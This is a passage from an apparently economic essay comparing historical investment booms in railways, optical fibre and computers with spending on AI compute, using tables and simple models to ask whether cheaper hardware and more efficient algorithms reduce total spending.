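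Real competition for mainframes came around 1990 from client/server systems, in which PCs handled the screen and simple tasks and requested shared data over a network from more powerful machines called servers. Networked small computers could now do jobs that had needed a mainframe. Mainframe capacity in corporate computing centres still grew, but more slowly, while server capacity grew faster and faster.

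Bresnahan and Greenstein studied why the switch took so long, using surveys of 12,545 American sites that had mainframes in 1989, more than half of all such sites, and following them until 1994. Organisations with the most complicated systems tended to move last, although they supposedly had the most to gain, because they had to redesign so much of their own work. Factory owners had faced a similar problem when they replaced line shafts with electric motors. The evidence did not fit very well with two popular explanations for the delay, that customers were locked in to IBM and its software and that computer departments were protecting their own jobs.

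Computing moved only partly from central machines to desktops. By 2000 nearly every office worker had a computer on their desk, but bank accounts, airline bookings and company records were still kept on central machines. Some of these were mainframes, and many were servers built with the same kinds of chips as PCs.

IBM's mainframe revenue still fell, from $13 billion in 1990 to an expected total of less than $7 billion in 1993, according to Louis Gerstner, who became chief executive that year. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. Customers were still adding mainframe capacity, but more slowly and at much lower prices per unit. Total American computer output rose slightly over the same three years, from $52.4 billion to $54.8 billion.

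## Railways and optical fibre: what happened when building ran ahead of use

Railways and internet optical-fibre cables succeeded as technologies but lost their investors a great deal of money. Construction collapsed while use kept growing. These booms match the commoditisation thesis's claim about spending better than steam engines or computers do, but mostly for a different reason. Construction fell because builders had built too far ahead of demand or could no longer find lenders.

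### Britain's railways after the mania

Britain's first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. In the mid-1840s investors rushed to buy railway shares in what is now called the Railway Mania. According to Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync*, an index of railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845, and investment peaked at roughly 7% of national income. Then costs exceeded projections, revenue fell short and credit tightened. By the end of the decade the index was about 65% below its peak, or about 30% below its 1843 level.

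The country still got its railways. Crafts reports that about 7,000 miles of track, including the main trunk routes, were open by the early 1850s, and that the railways' capital stock was worth 30% of GDP by 1855. The table gives Crafts's estimates for the rest of the century.

| | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in railway capital per worker | 22.8% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
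| Yearly growth in railway productivity | 1.9% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Railway revenue as a share of GDP | 1.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Railway profits as a share of GDP | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

The 22.8% growth rate is high partly because Britain started with almost no railways. The later slowdown is more informative. If a capital stock is worth 30% of GDP, growing it by 5.9% a year takes new investment of about 1.8% of GDP, while growing it by 0.4% takes about 0.1%. Actual investment was higher in both periods, because the workforce was growing and old track needed replacing, but it still fell a great deal.

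Trains ran about 60 million miles a year in the early 1850s, 200 million by the mid-1870s and a little over 400 million in 1910. The network eventually reached about 20,000 miles, so each mile of line carried more than twice as many trains as it had in the 1850s. Better engines, track, brakes and signals made this possible and reduced the need for new lines.

Customers spent more on rail travel and freight even as construction faded. The productivity figures imply that the real cost of carrying a given load roughly halved between 1850 and 1870, then fell by another third by 1910. Yet railway revenue grew from 1% of GDP to 6%. Whether spending on railways fell once they became cheap therefore depends on whether one counts what customers paid to use them or what was spent on building lines.

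The crash of the 1840s also came long before the market was saturated. Britain built about 13,000 more miles of railway after 1850, and railway capital per worker more than tripled between 1850 and 1870.

### Borrowed money and the panic of 1873

The American boom relied much more on debt. In the seven years after the Civil War ended in 1865, the country's railway network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles, according to the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026). Construction spending averaged about 2.5% of GDP through the 1870s and 1880s, and peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP.

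These figures are now used to judge the scale of AI spending. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, cites a Brookings paper that puts railway spending at 2.24% of GDP and projects that AI construction will average 3.22% through 2032. The railway figure measures what investors spent, while the AI figure depends on companies carrying out their plans.

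Bonds paid for more than three-quarters of American railway construction. A company can skip a dividend in a bad year, but it has to pay interest on its bonds. Suppose a line cost $10 million to build, and $7.5 million of that came from bonds paying 7%, so the company owes $525,000 a year in interest. If its profit before interest falls from $600,000 to $500,000, it defaults, even though the trains still earn far more than they cost to run. It then makes sense for the creditors to take over the railway and keep it running.

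By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the country's 350 railway companies were paying dividends. Several had built lines along the same routes as competitors, and many had built through states with too few people to fill the trains. European investors, who had bought many of the railways' bonds, lost interest after war broke out between France and Prussia in 1870.

Jay Cooke, the best-known banker in the United States, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By the beginning of 1873 he had raised $14 million. He began lending the railway his depositors' money, and on September 18 his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for ten days. Within two years a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost ceased.

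In EconoFact's simpler account, railways went bankrupt because they were trying to sell more bonds than investors wanted to buy. Ahamed's evidence suggests that they were short of both money and traffic. It matters which shortage was worse, because a line that cannot find lenders this year may still be worth building in ten years.

Later events suggest that much demand remained. Ahamed estimates that the panic set the network back by about five years. Smaller booms followed in 1881 and 1893, and each ended in a bust. The average of 2.5% of GDP includes the slump of the 1870s, so railway spending over those two decades was very unstable but did not stay low after the first crash.

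### How fast the internet was growing

Optical fibre carries data as pulses of light through thin strands of glass. In the late 1990s, telephone companies and start-ups laid huge amounts of it across the United States and under the oceans. Many of these companies believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that traffic doubled every three or four months during 1995 and 1996, then returned to doubling about once a year. The claim that it was doubling every 100 days had therefore been true, but only for those two years. Traffic on American backbones, the internet's main long-distance links, rose from about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996 to between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000, an increase of 13 to 23 times. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have increased about 25,000 times.

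In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced how the claim had spread. A US Department of Commerce paper of April 1998 attributed it to UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. The department's source was a paper by the software company Inktomi, which in turn credited UUNET's Mike O'Dell. In another message, Odlyzko pointed out that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about how quickly UUNET was adding capacity to its own network, but the claim came to be repeated as one about use of the whole internet.

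Overestimating traffic growth made spare capacity look much less risky than it was. If a network is 10% full and traffic doubles every 100 days, the network fills up in 11 months, and its owner should already be ordering more cable. If traffic doubles once a year, the network takes more than three years to fill, during which the owner has to pay interest and competitors may build their own networks.

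Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that changes in technology and regulation started the boom and made the industry's future very hard to forecast. Even a company with accurate traffic figures could have misjudged how many rivals would enter the market.

### Why so much fibre stayed dark

By June 2001, only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Companies had laid 100 million miles of fibre in two years while spending $35 billion on their networks. Fast local connections were also scarce, so many homes and offices could not have used the long-distance capacity even if it had been free.

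The 5% figure exaggerates the waste. Spread over 100 million miles of fibre, $35 billion comes to $350 a mile, because one cable holds many strands. Most of the money for a new route goes on getting permission, digging the trench and laying the cable, so it makes sense for a company that has decided to dig to put in far more strands than it needs.

Better equipment also multiplied what each strand could carry. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends several colours of light through the same strand, each carrying its own stream of data. An operator that replaced one channel of 2.5 gigabits per second with 80 channels of 10 gigabits per second raised the strand's capacity 320-fold without laying new fibre. Traffic grew far less than that over the four years to 2000, so the improvement that made data cheap to carry also left many strands unused.

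Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports an estimate that traffic filled 5 to 15% of the backbone's fully provisioned capacity. This measures the glut better than a count of unlit fibres does, but still imperfectly, because networks need spare capacity for busy hours and broken cables. The article attributes the low use partly to the number of competing carriers, which had split the traffic among themselves.

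Some of the apparent overbuilding came from counting the same route more than once. If one carrier digs a 1,000-mile route and leases strands to two others, all three can report a 1,000-mile network, although only one trench exists. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separated the miles that American carriers owned from those they shared through swaps and leases, and concluded that entry had been excessive only in the shared miles. That is good evidence against the idea that carriers dug far too many trenches to keep rivals out, but it is little evidence of whether customers wanted the capacity. The prices that owners later accepted for their networks suggest that customers did not yet want much of it.

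### Orders fell much faster than prices

American businesses' spending on communications equipment doubled between 1995 and 2000, then fell 29% in two years. The table shows indexes calculated from the growth rates in Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. They cover all kinds of communications equipment, much of it unrelated to long-distance fibre.

| Year | Spending (1995 = 100) | Price | Quantity |
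|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2000 | 206 | 84 | 245 |
| 2001 | 162 | 81 | 201 |
| 2002 | 146 | 79 | 186 |
| 2003 | 169 | 77 | 218 |

Between 2000 and 2002, the official price index fell by only 6%, while the quantity of equipment that companies bought fell by 24%. This fits poorly with the thesis that cheaper hardware brings spending down. Doms thinks the index missed much of the fall in prices. If so, the quantity fell by less than the table shows, and falling prices explain more of the drop in spending.

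Equipment prices alone would not have been enough to predict the fall in technology investment in 2001. Doms compared actual investment in computers, software and communications equipment with the predictions of a model used at the Federal Reserve, in which the falling cost of equipment was the main reason for growth. The model predicted investment well from 1994 to 1998. For 2001, it predicted growth of 7.9% after inflation, but investment fell by 7.8%. Doms found that telecom companies had greatly worsened the swing by overspending in 2000 and then cutting back sharply.

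Construction figures would not have been much help either. Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures* reports that revenue peaked in 1998 but capital expenditure did not peak until 2000, because companies had signed contracts to build networks over two or three years. North American carriers still spent $77 billion in 2001, when they finished most of those networks.

By 2003 spending on communications equipment was rising again and was 69% above its 1995 level, so the bust had not erased all of the boom's growth. The 2003 figure is too early to show whether spending ever returned to its peak.

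### How often building booms end in a bust

Railways and fibre are famous partly because they went wrong, so they may give a misleading idea of how often booms end badly. William Gildea tried to correct for this by studying nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarises the results. About 200 of the technologies had a boom that required a large physical build-out, and three in four of those booms ended in a bust. British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s are among the examples. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

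The 58% is the median fall among only those booms that went bust. About 75 booms, or three in eight of all the building booms, had falls at least that large. An investor who read the two headline figures together might well think the typical boom ended that badly.

The results also depend on what counts as a boom or a bust, and the summary defines neither. If a bust means a fall in share prices beyond some threshold, the median fall will be large partly because smaller falls are excluded. Historians are also more likely to have recorded a boom if it ended in disaster, while an industry that grew quickly and then slowed may never have been called a boom. The 200 cases are not independent, because one financial crisis can end several booms at once. I expect a stricter count to give a figure below three in four, though probably not low enough to be reassuring.

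Separate research cited in *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* seems to support this. Of 51 innovations from the 19th and 20th centuries, 37 (73%) led to bubbles. Because that is a share of all the innovations studied, the comparable figure from Gildea's data is about 150 building busts among nearly 800 technologies, or 19%. The gap is probably so large because the list of 51 consists mainly of famous inventions, which attract the most speculation. AI is also famous, so the higher figure may be more relevant.

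Gildea's full study appeared in a publication that sells investors research, including warnings of this kind, but the summary is not especially gloomy about AI. Warren and Gildea think AI resembles past busts because it relies on outside money, much of it debt, and because investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI. But they estimate that revenue currently more than covers the yearly cost of the data centres in service, whereas the earlier builders built before they had enough paying customers.

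Share prices are also only an indirect measure of spending. British railway shares lost most of their value in the 1840s, but two decades of heavy building followed.

### What a bust leaves behind

Investors' losses can benefit other people. Between 2000 and 2004, American companies sold more than $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure to foreign buyers for $4 billion, according to OECD estimates reported by Caslon. A 10% return on $30 billion is $3 billion a year, but on $4 billion it is only $400 million, so the new owners could charge customers much less.

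Kshirsagar argues that railways, electricity and telecoms all followed this pattern, and that AI may break it. Track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s. Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips stay useful for only one to three years, so a data centre full of two-year-old chips would be worth little to a newcomer after a crash. Only the hyperscalers, which run the largest data centres and have other income, could afford to keep replacing the chips.

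Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, had the impression that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried any data because better fibre came on the market. In some cases companies pulled the new fibre through empty conduits left over from the boom. Magorian, an engineer, replied there that most long-distance fibre of that period should still work with modern equipment. Both could be right, since companies don't always use what still works. Communications of the ACM also describes companies laying new cable while miles of old fibre sat unconnected.

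If the conduits were often worth more than the fibre inside them, the useful assets left after an AI bust might be the buildings and their power connections. These last much longer than chips, and a newcomer could buy them cheaply. But the newcomer would still have to pay full price for new chips, which would cost much more than pulling new fibre through an old conduit.

Short-lived equipment also changes what happens to spending. Since yearly purchases cover both growth and replacement, a stock K that grows at a rate g and lasts L years needs purchases of roughly

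K·(g + 1/L)

If a stock of 100 units of equipment grows by 30% one year and then stops growing, annual purchases fall by 90%, from 32.5 to 3.25, when the equipment lasts 40 years, but by only 32%, from 63.3 to 43.3, when it lasts three. A halt in growth would therefore hurt chip makers less than it hurt railway builders, as long as data-centre owners kept replacing their chips. Owners short of money might instead run old chips for longer or let capacity shrink. Sales would then fall further, but the glut would also clear sooner than it did for railways or fibre.

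### Who would keep the gains from AI

Kshirsagar also expects AI to be different because its owners can claim more of the benefits. Railways charged by weight and distance, so a farmer who grew more valuable crops for a distant market kept most of the extra income. The railways could not easily see which farms were doing well, and they knew little about running one. AI companies charge for every piece of text their models process. They can also see what their customers are building, and they often sell competing products. Kshirsagar calls the customer's position "renting cognition", because the model does much of the thinking that a business would once have done with its own software.

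The railways that failed in 1873 could not earn enough to pay their bondholders. Competing lines and empty trains explain this better than regulation, which Kshirsagar says did much to hold the railways back. Congress did not pass the Interstate Commerce Act until 1887, and by his account it took nearly two more decades to become effective. Competition between AI companies could similarly keep their prices down, however much they know about their customers.

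If Kshirsagar is right about the owners' power, however, the commoditisation thesis is less likely to hold. Past builders went bankrupt partly because other people got the benefits of their networks. Companies that can keep more of the benefits of their data centres may, as he acknowledges, earn enough to justify building them, and would then have good reason to keep buying chips.

He makes an exception for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They give customers an alternative when a large company charges too much, so more of the gains would spread to the businesses that use AI. Kshirsagar suggests they could be the lasting asset that a bust leaves behind, if governments support them, for example by providing public access to compute. A downloaded model does not wear out, but running it takes chips, and after a crash someone would still have to pay to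 train its successors.

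## Computer spending after 2000: saturation, smartphones and cloud data centres

Railway building recovered within a few years of most crashes, but American spending on computers did not recover in the same way after 2000. For most of the next quarter-century, the thesis's claim about spending held up well. In 2016 American businesses spent $99 billion on computers, about $4 billion less than in 2000, but got roughly three times as much computing for the money.

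The table shows business investment in computers as a share of total output. The investment figures come from *Private fixed investment* and the output figures from *Gross Domestic Product*, both published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. The price column comes from the bureau's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, which adjusts for quality. Quantity is spending divided by price.

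| Year | Investment in computers | Share of GDP | Price (2000 = 100) | Quantity (2000 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $31.6bn | 0.78% | 1,428 | 2 |
| 1991 | $37.7bn | 0.61% | 630 | 6 |
| 2000 | $103.2bn | 1.01% | 100 | 100 |
| 2002 | $79.7bn | 0.73% | 72 | 108 |
| 2007 | $95.4bn | 0.66% | 42 | 222 |
| 2012 | $103.5bn | 0.64% | 32 | 311 |
| 2016 | $99.5bn | 0.53% | 31 | 306 |
| 2022 | $160.3bn | 0.62% | 32 | 485 |
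| 2024 | $178.7bn | 0.61% | 32 | 538 |

The official price index for computers fell by two-thirds between 2000 and 2010, then hardly moved after 2012. Processors and disks kept improving, so the index probably missed some of the progress. That doesn't affect computer spending's share of GDP, which is calculated from dollar amounts that aren't adjusted for price changes.

### What the series leaves out

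Epoch AI's figures of about 1% of GDP in 2000 and 0.6% in early 2025 match this series closely. Epoch AI describes the later figure as spending on all computing hardware, but the series covers only investment by private businesses. It leaves out computers bought by households and governments, and all phones and network equipment. Jorgenson's figures, in which computers reached 1% of GDP as early as 1986, measured production for businesses, households and governments.

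Epoch AI suggests that spending fell when consumer markets became saturated. Its example is the mobile phone, since someone who can only use one at a time has little use for a second. This is a reasonable point about phones, but the spending series never included consumers' phones, so saturation among phone buyers can't have brought it down.

Including phones would make the decline look smaller. If Americans bought 150 million smartphones in 2016 at an average of $400 each, they spent $60 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. That is about two-thirds of the fall in the business share since 2000. These are round numbers chosen to show the scale, but they suggest that part of the apparent decline depends on whether phones count as computers.

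### Which explanations fit the dates

More than half of the share's fall between 2000 and 2016 had happened by 2002, and almost three-quarters by 2007. Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, and Amazon had started renting out servers only the year before. Smartphones and rented computing may have kept spending low later, but they came too late to explain most of the drop.

The crash in internet and telecom shares fits the early dates much better. Doms found that internet and telecom companies had bought far more equipment than they turned out to need. Some firms had also replaced computers early, fearing that older ones would fail when the year changed to 2000. Doms thinks this "Y2K" problem played at most a minor part, but McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* (2004) treats it as one of the main causes of the boom in computer spending. The effects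 of a crash or early replacement should wear off after a few years, but the share was lower in 2007 than in 2002, so something else must have kept it down.

One possible explanation is that firms kept their PCs longer. If an office with 1,200 PCs replaces each one after four years instead of three, it buys 300 a year instead of 400 for as long as it keeps to that schedule. Doms suggests that new software made PCs obsolete unusually quickly in the late 1990s and that this effect then weakened. He found much circumstantial evidence for this but could not quantify the effect.

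The other possible explanation is that offices were saturated. Doms (2005), in *IT Investment*, pointed out that companies built their first networks and adopted many kinds of software for the first time in the 1990s, and afterwards were mostly upgrading. He saw tentative signs that they had become less responsive to falling prices. Saturation is compatible with the threefold rise in quantity because the index counts a faster PC as more computing. A company that already had a PC on every desk could buy much more computing power by replacing its old PCs with the same number of faster ones.

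The figures support Doms's suspicion about prices, though not very strongly. If demand would have grown in line with GDP at constant inflation-adjusted prices, the price elasticity was about 1.2 between 1980 and 2000 and 0.7 between 2000 and 2012. But 2000 was the peak of a boom, and starting from 2002 instead gives 0.9. The true figure is even closer to 1 if the official index missed some of the fall in prices. When prices are falling, an elasticity slightly below 1 is enough to make spending shrink slowly as a share of GDP, even without a large loss of interest in computers.

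### When PC and smartphone sales peaked

Market researchers estimate that worldwide PC shipments peaked at around 360 million in 2011. American businesses' spending on computers had peaked as a share of GDP more than a decade earlier. PC shipments fell to about 260 million in 2018, then rose to nearly 350 million in 2021, when the pandemic had people working and studying at home. By 2023 they were down to roughly 250 million. Smartphone shipments peaked at about 1.47 billion in 2016 and were below 1.2 billion in 2023.

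Computer spending relative to GDP turned down in the United States eleven years before worldwide PC sales levelled off. The share of American households with a computer rose from just over half in 2000 to about three-quarters in 2011. PC sales were therefore a late sign that the boom in business spending was over.

The decline in PC sales after 2011 fits the idea that phones and tablets took over some uses, such as email, browsing and games. The rebound in 2021 suggests that the substitution was only partial, since people who suddenly had to do office work at home bought PCs. Phones also greatly increased the number of computers in the world. In their peak year, smartphone makers shipped four times as many devices as PC makers did in theirs.

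### Back to shared machines

While personal devices multiplied, much of the computing behind them moved to large data centres. In this arrangement, usually called cloud computing, customers rent processing and storage over the internet and pay for what they use, instead of owning the equipment. Clarke, who has written on the term's history, notes that people commonly trace the term to a 2006 talk by Google's chief executive.

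Virtual machines made renting practical. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual ones, each with its own operating system and share of the processor and memory. Several customers can use the same server without seeing each other's data. A customer can start a virtual machine within minutes and stop paying for it an hour later, and the provider can give the freed capacity to someone else.

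The saving comes from pooling demand, as it did for power stations, except that computing demand often jumps around unpredictably instead of following the time of day. Suppose n firms each need m servers on average, with a standard deviation of d (a measure of how far demand typically strays from the average). A cautious firm might own enough servers to cover three standard deviations above its average, so the firms need n·(m + 3d) servers between them. If their busy periods are unrelated, the ups and downs partly cancel, and a shared provider needs only

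n·m + 3d·√n

If 100 firms each need 10 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and their demand varies independently, sharing servers reduces the total they need from 2,500 to 1,150. Both totals allow for demand three standard deviations above average. Firms that are all busy at the same time, such as shops before Christmas, save much less.

As with shared generators, hardware spending then falls unless demand more than doubles. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (2018), by the economists David Byrne, Carol Corrado and Daniel Sichel, suggests that cloud providers' fuller use of their machines may be one reason official investment figures stayed so weak. This is a plausible explanation for the later part of the fall, after 2007.

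Customers quickly took to renting. *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the same research, reports that prices of basic cloud services fell at double-digit annual rates between 2014 and 2016. Revenue from web services grew 70% in 2015 and 55% in 2016. Many customers were closing or shrinking their own server rooms, so this growth does not show that demand was very elastic.

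The providers' investment grew to match. The Federal Reserve's *Own-Account IT Equipment Investment, Accessible Data* (2017) puts the capital spending of large American cloud companies at $10.7 billion in 2006 and $51.6 billion in 2016, when it first passed that of the big telecom companies. By 2022 Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone were spending about $150 billion a year, though a good part of Amazon's share went on warehouses. Renting out machines was also profitable. In 2022 Amazon's cloud division earned an operating profit of about $23 billion on revenue of $80 billion.

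Carr's 2005 prediction that companies would hand their computing to a few central providers was largely right about servers, but the shift took longer than readers at the time might have expected. Investment in computing and communications equipment outside the IT service industries still grew by 2.9% a year between 2009 and 2015, more slowly than GDP. Investment in data centres outside the cloud started to fall only after 2015.

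Cloud data centres partly reversed the PC era's decentralisation of computing. People kept their laptops and acquired phones, but much of what they did on them, such as searching the web or storing photos, depended on a distant data centre. An office worker who might have used a server down the hall in 2000 often had a more powerful computer on the desk by 2022 and rented time on a server hundreds of miles away.

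### How much of the fall is a measurement problem?

Imports do not reduce measured computer investment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that investment from manufacturers' shipments and trade data, so a server from Taiwan counts just as an American one does. The Bureau subtracts imports separately when it calculates GDP. That is why Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) could show AI investment adding to American growth in late 2026 while imports subtracted about as much.

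Renting should not distort the total either, as long as the provider buys finished servers. The customer's rent counts as a running cost, but the provider's purchase counts as an investment, so the server is still counted once. However, the largest providers often don't buy finished servers.

Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2017), in *Own-Account IT Equipment Investment*, explain that Google or Facebook designs a server, pays a contract manufacturer to make it, and adds essential software in its own data centre. The national accounts may record the manufacturer's product as electronic components, which count as supplies that a company uses up, like paper or electricity. American IT service companies used $58 billion of electronics as supplies in 2015, about twice as much as in 2007, yet sold no finished electronics. The economists inferred that the companies had been building equipment for themselves.

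Adding those components to official investment in computing and communications equipment turns a $13 billion fall between 2007 and 2015 into an $18 billion rise. It changes the share of GDP much less, partly because companies were already using $21 billion of such components in 2000. Even if every component in both years had gone into computers, computer investment would have fallen from 1.21% of GDP in 2000 to 0.87% in 2015, compared with 1.01% to 0.55% in the official figures. The correction therefore removes at most about a quarter of the fall, and less if telecom companies used many of the parts, as they seem to have done, or if later revisions already include some of the equipment.

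Klein (2026) warned in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* that official figures might still be missing some of what data-centre owners were doing. But the decline in business spending on computers before the AI boom looks mostly real.

### Being wrong for twenty years

Computer spending as a share of GDP more than doubled between 1980 and 2000. A forecaster who expected that growth to continue would have predicted 2.3% by 2020, almost four times the actual 0.59%. Price trends would not have helped the forecaster spot the mistake, because prices had been falling for forty years by 2000 and kept falling for another ten while spending dropped.

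A forecast of permanent decline would also have been wrong, as it would have been in the early 1990s, just before the web revived demand. After its 2016 low, the share was rising again by 2018, several years before the AI boom. On the bureau's quarterly figures, it passed its 1999 high in the first quarter of 2026, at 1.21%. By then AI had given companies a new reason to buy computers, much as the web had, but more than 25 years had passed since the earlier high. Few suppliers or lenders could have waited that long for demand to catch up.

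The change was also hard to see while it was happening. The figures Doms had in 2004 implied that business spending on computers was about 4% higher at the end of 2003 than at the end of 2000, which made the slump look over. Current figures show that spending was still 19% below its level at the end of 2000.

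## Does more efficient AI need less hardware? The argument that began in 2025

In January 2025 many investors decided that AI might need far fewer expensive chips than they had thought. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released two open-weight models, V3 and R1, which came close to the best American ones and had apparently taken little computing to train. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by invoking the Jevons paradox and predicting that more efficient AI would become a commodity that people could not get enough of. He and the investors selling Nvidia's shares both expected AI to get cheaper, but they disagreed about how that would affect spending.

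### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar ability released five months earlier. Pethokoukis's *DeepSeek drama the optimistic case* puts DeepSeek's claimed cost at $5.6 million and notes that some on Wall Street wanted more clarity about it. The figure works out to a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excludes salaries and earlier experiments.

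Much of the saving came from V3's design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). V3 has 671 billion parameters but splits most of them among "experts" and uses only about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek also found a better way to spread work evenly among the experts, and compressed the model's record of earlier text, which also makes the model cheaper to run.

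Epoch AI did not consider V3 very unusual, because the compute needed for a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year. At that rate an elevenfold reduction takes a little over two years, so part of the gap with Llama probably comes from Meta choosing an older, simpler design.

### The reply to both sides

The fullest reply to the investors appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts give their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch's. The post argued that better algorithms would raise spending on compute, but it did not accept coal as proof, because greater efficiency usually reduces total use in modern energy markets. Its test was whether cheaper AI would take a larger share of spending, which happens if the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else is above one.

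Epoch AI gave two reasons to expect hardware spending to rise as AI becomes more efficient. A better algorithm gets more out of every chip, so a very large training run becomes more worthwhile (the performance effect). Cheaper AI can also replace other things that firms pay for, especially labour (the substitution effect).

The main evidence was that spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This disproves the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it is much weaker evidence that efficiency caused the growth, since investors' enthusiasm and better chips could also have caused it. More recent figures have the same limitation, because nobody knows what the companies would have spent with worse algorithms. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter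 of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes cutting the cost of serving a model by 20% and still needing more compute.

The reply also conceded that AI could follow the same pattern as the PC. Once nearly everyone has a good model for routine tasks, halving the compute it needs might halve the compute people use.

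### How fast are algorithms improving?

Estimates of how much less compute a given capability needs each year vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The error bars on the published estimates it collected run from 1.1 to 300.

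Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models that match a capability someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because developers can train a small model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

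*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions claims of rapid exponential gains. Its example is nanochat, a recent program that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and costs 600 times less to train. That is a factor of 2.5 a year over about seven years, and some of it must come from cheaper hardware.

The fastest of these rates are a poor guide to what leading companies will spend. Distillation mostly lets more people train a model as good as an existing one, which Epoch AI calls an access effect, but it does little to help the company with the best model build a better one. It is also hard to infer a trend from comparisons between leading companies. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, but it came out only a month later. The field could hardly have improved that much in a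 month, so most of the gap must come from differences between the two companies.

### When a better algorithm justifies a bigger training run

The performance effect is based on scaling laws, which predict that models improve as developers train them with more compute. These laws don't predict how much the improvement is worth, which a company also needs to know when deciding how much to spend.

Let C be the compute in a training run, p its price, and a the efficiency of the algorithm, so that aC is the "effective compute". Suppose every doubling of effective compute adds the same sum to the company's revenue. Its profit is then

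k·ln(aC) − p·C

where k sets the value of a doubling. One more unit of compute earns k/C and costs p, so the best choice is C = k/p. The efficiency term has dropped out, and a better algorithm gives the company a better model for exactly the same budget.

If each doubling instead raises revenue by 41%, the best budget doubles whenever efficiency doubles. If each doubling is worth less than the one before, the best budget shrinks. Epoch AI's performance effect therefore depends on improvements becoming more valuable as models get better. That could easily happen if a model that can finish a whole job is worth much more than one that can do half of it, but scaling laws don't establish that it will.

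Research on where the efficiency gains came from provides better support for the performance effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI reports that in the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold in a small training run and 26-fold in a run thirty times larger.

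An improvement like that is worth most in large training runs. It would raise the best budget by about 42% even if every doubling of effective compute were worth a fixed sum. But the experiments were tiny, and applying their results to a leading model means extrapolating about 100,000-fold. Better training data may also explain much of the measured progress. Epoch AI expects the innovations in V3 to work at very large scales too, which would give DeepSeek's rivals a reason to buy more chips.

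### Could compute cost as much as labour?

Epoch AI's boldest claim is that compute's share of American GDP could rise a hundredfold if AI could do all human work. Computing hardware accounted for 0.6% of GDP in early 2025, while pay for workers makes up about 60%. Firms would have good reason to spend as much on such AI as they now spend on people.

This is a claim about what firms would be willing to pay, but they would pay that much only if they had to. Suppose a worker costs $50 an hour and a machine can do the same work with $2 worth of chips and electricity. A firm would pay up to $50 for the machine's work, but a seller charging that much makes a profit of $48, so rivals will build data centres to undercut it. If they can get enough chips, the price falls towards $2.

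The table uses invented numbers. Firms first pay for 20 billion hours of human work at $50 an hour, a wage bill of $1,000 billion, and then switch entirely to machines. In the rows with plentiful compute, demand follows the formula from the opening section.

| Supply of compute | Price elasticity of demand | Price per hour of work | Hours bought | Spending on machine work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | any | $50 | 20bn | $1,000bn |
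| Plentiful | 0 | $2 | 20bn | $40bn |
| Plentiful | 0.7 | $2 | 190bn | $381bn |
| Plentiful | 1 | $2 | 500bn | $1,000bn |
| Plentiful | 1.2 | $2 | 952bn | $1,904bn |

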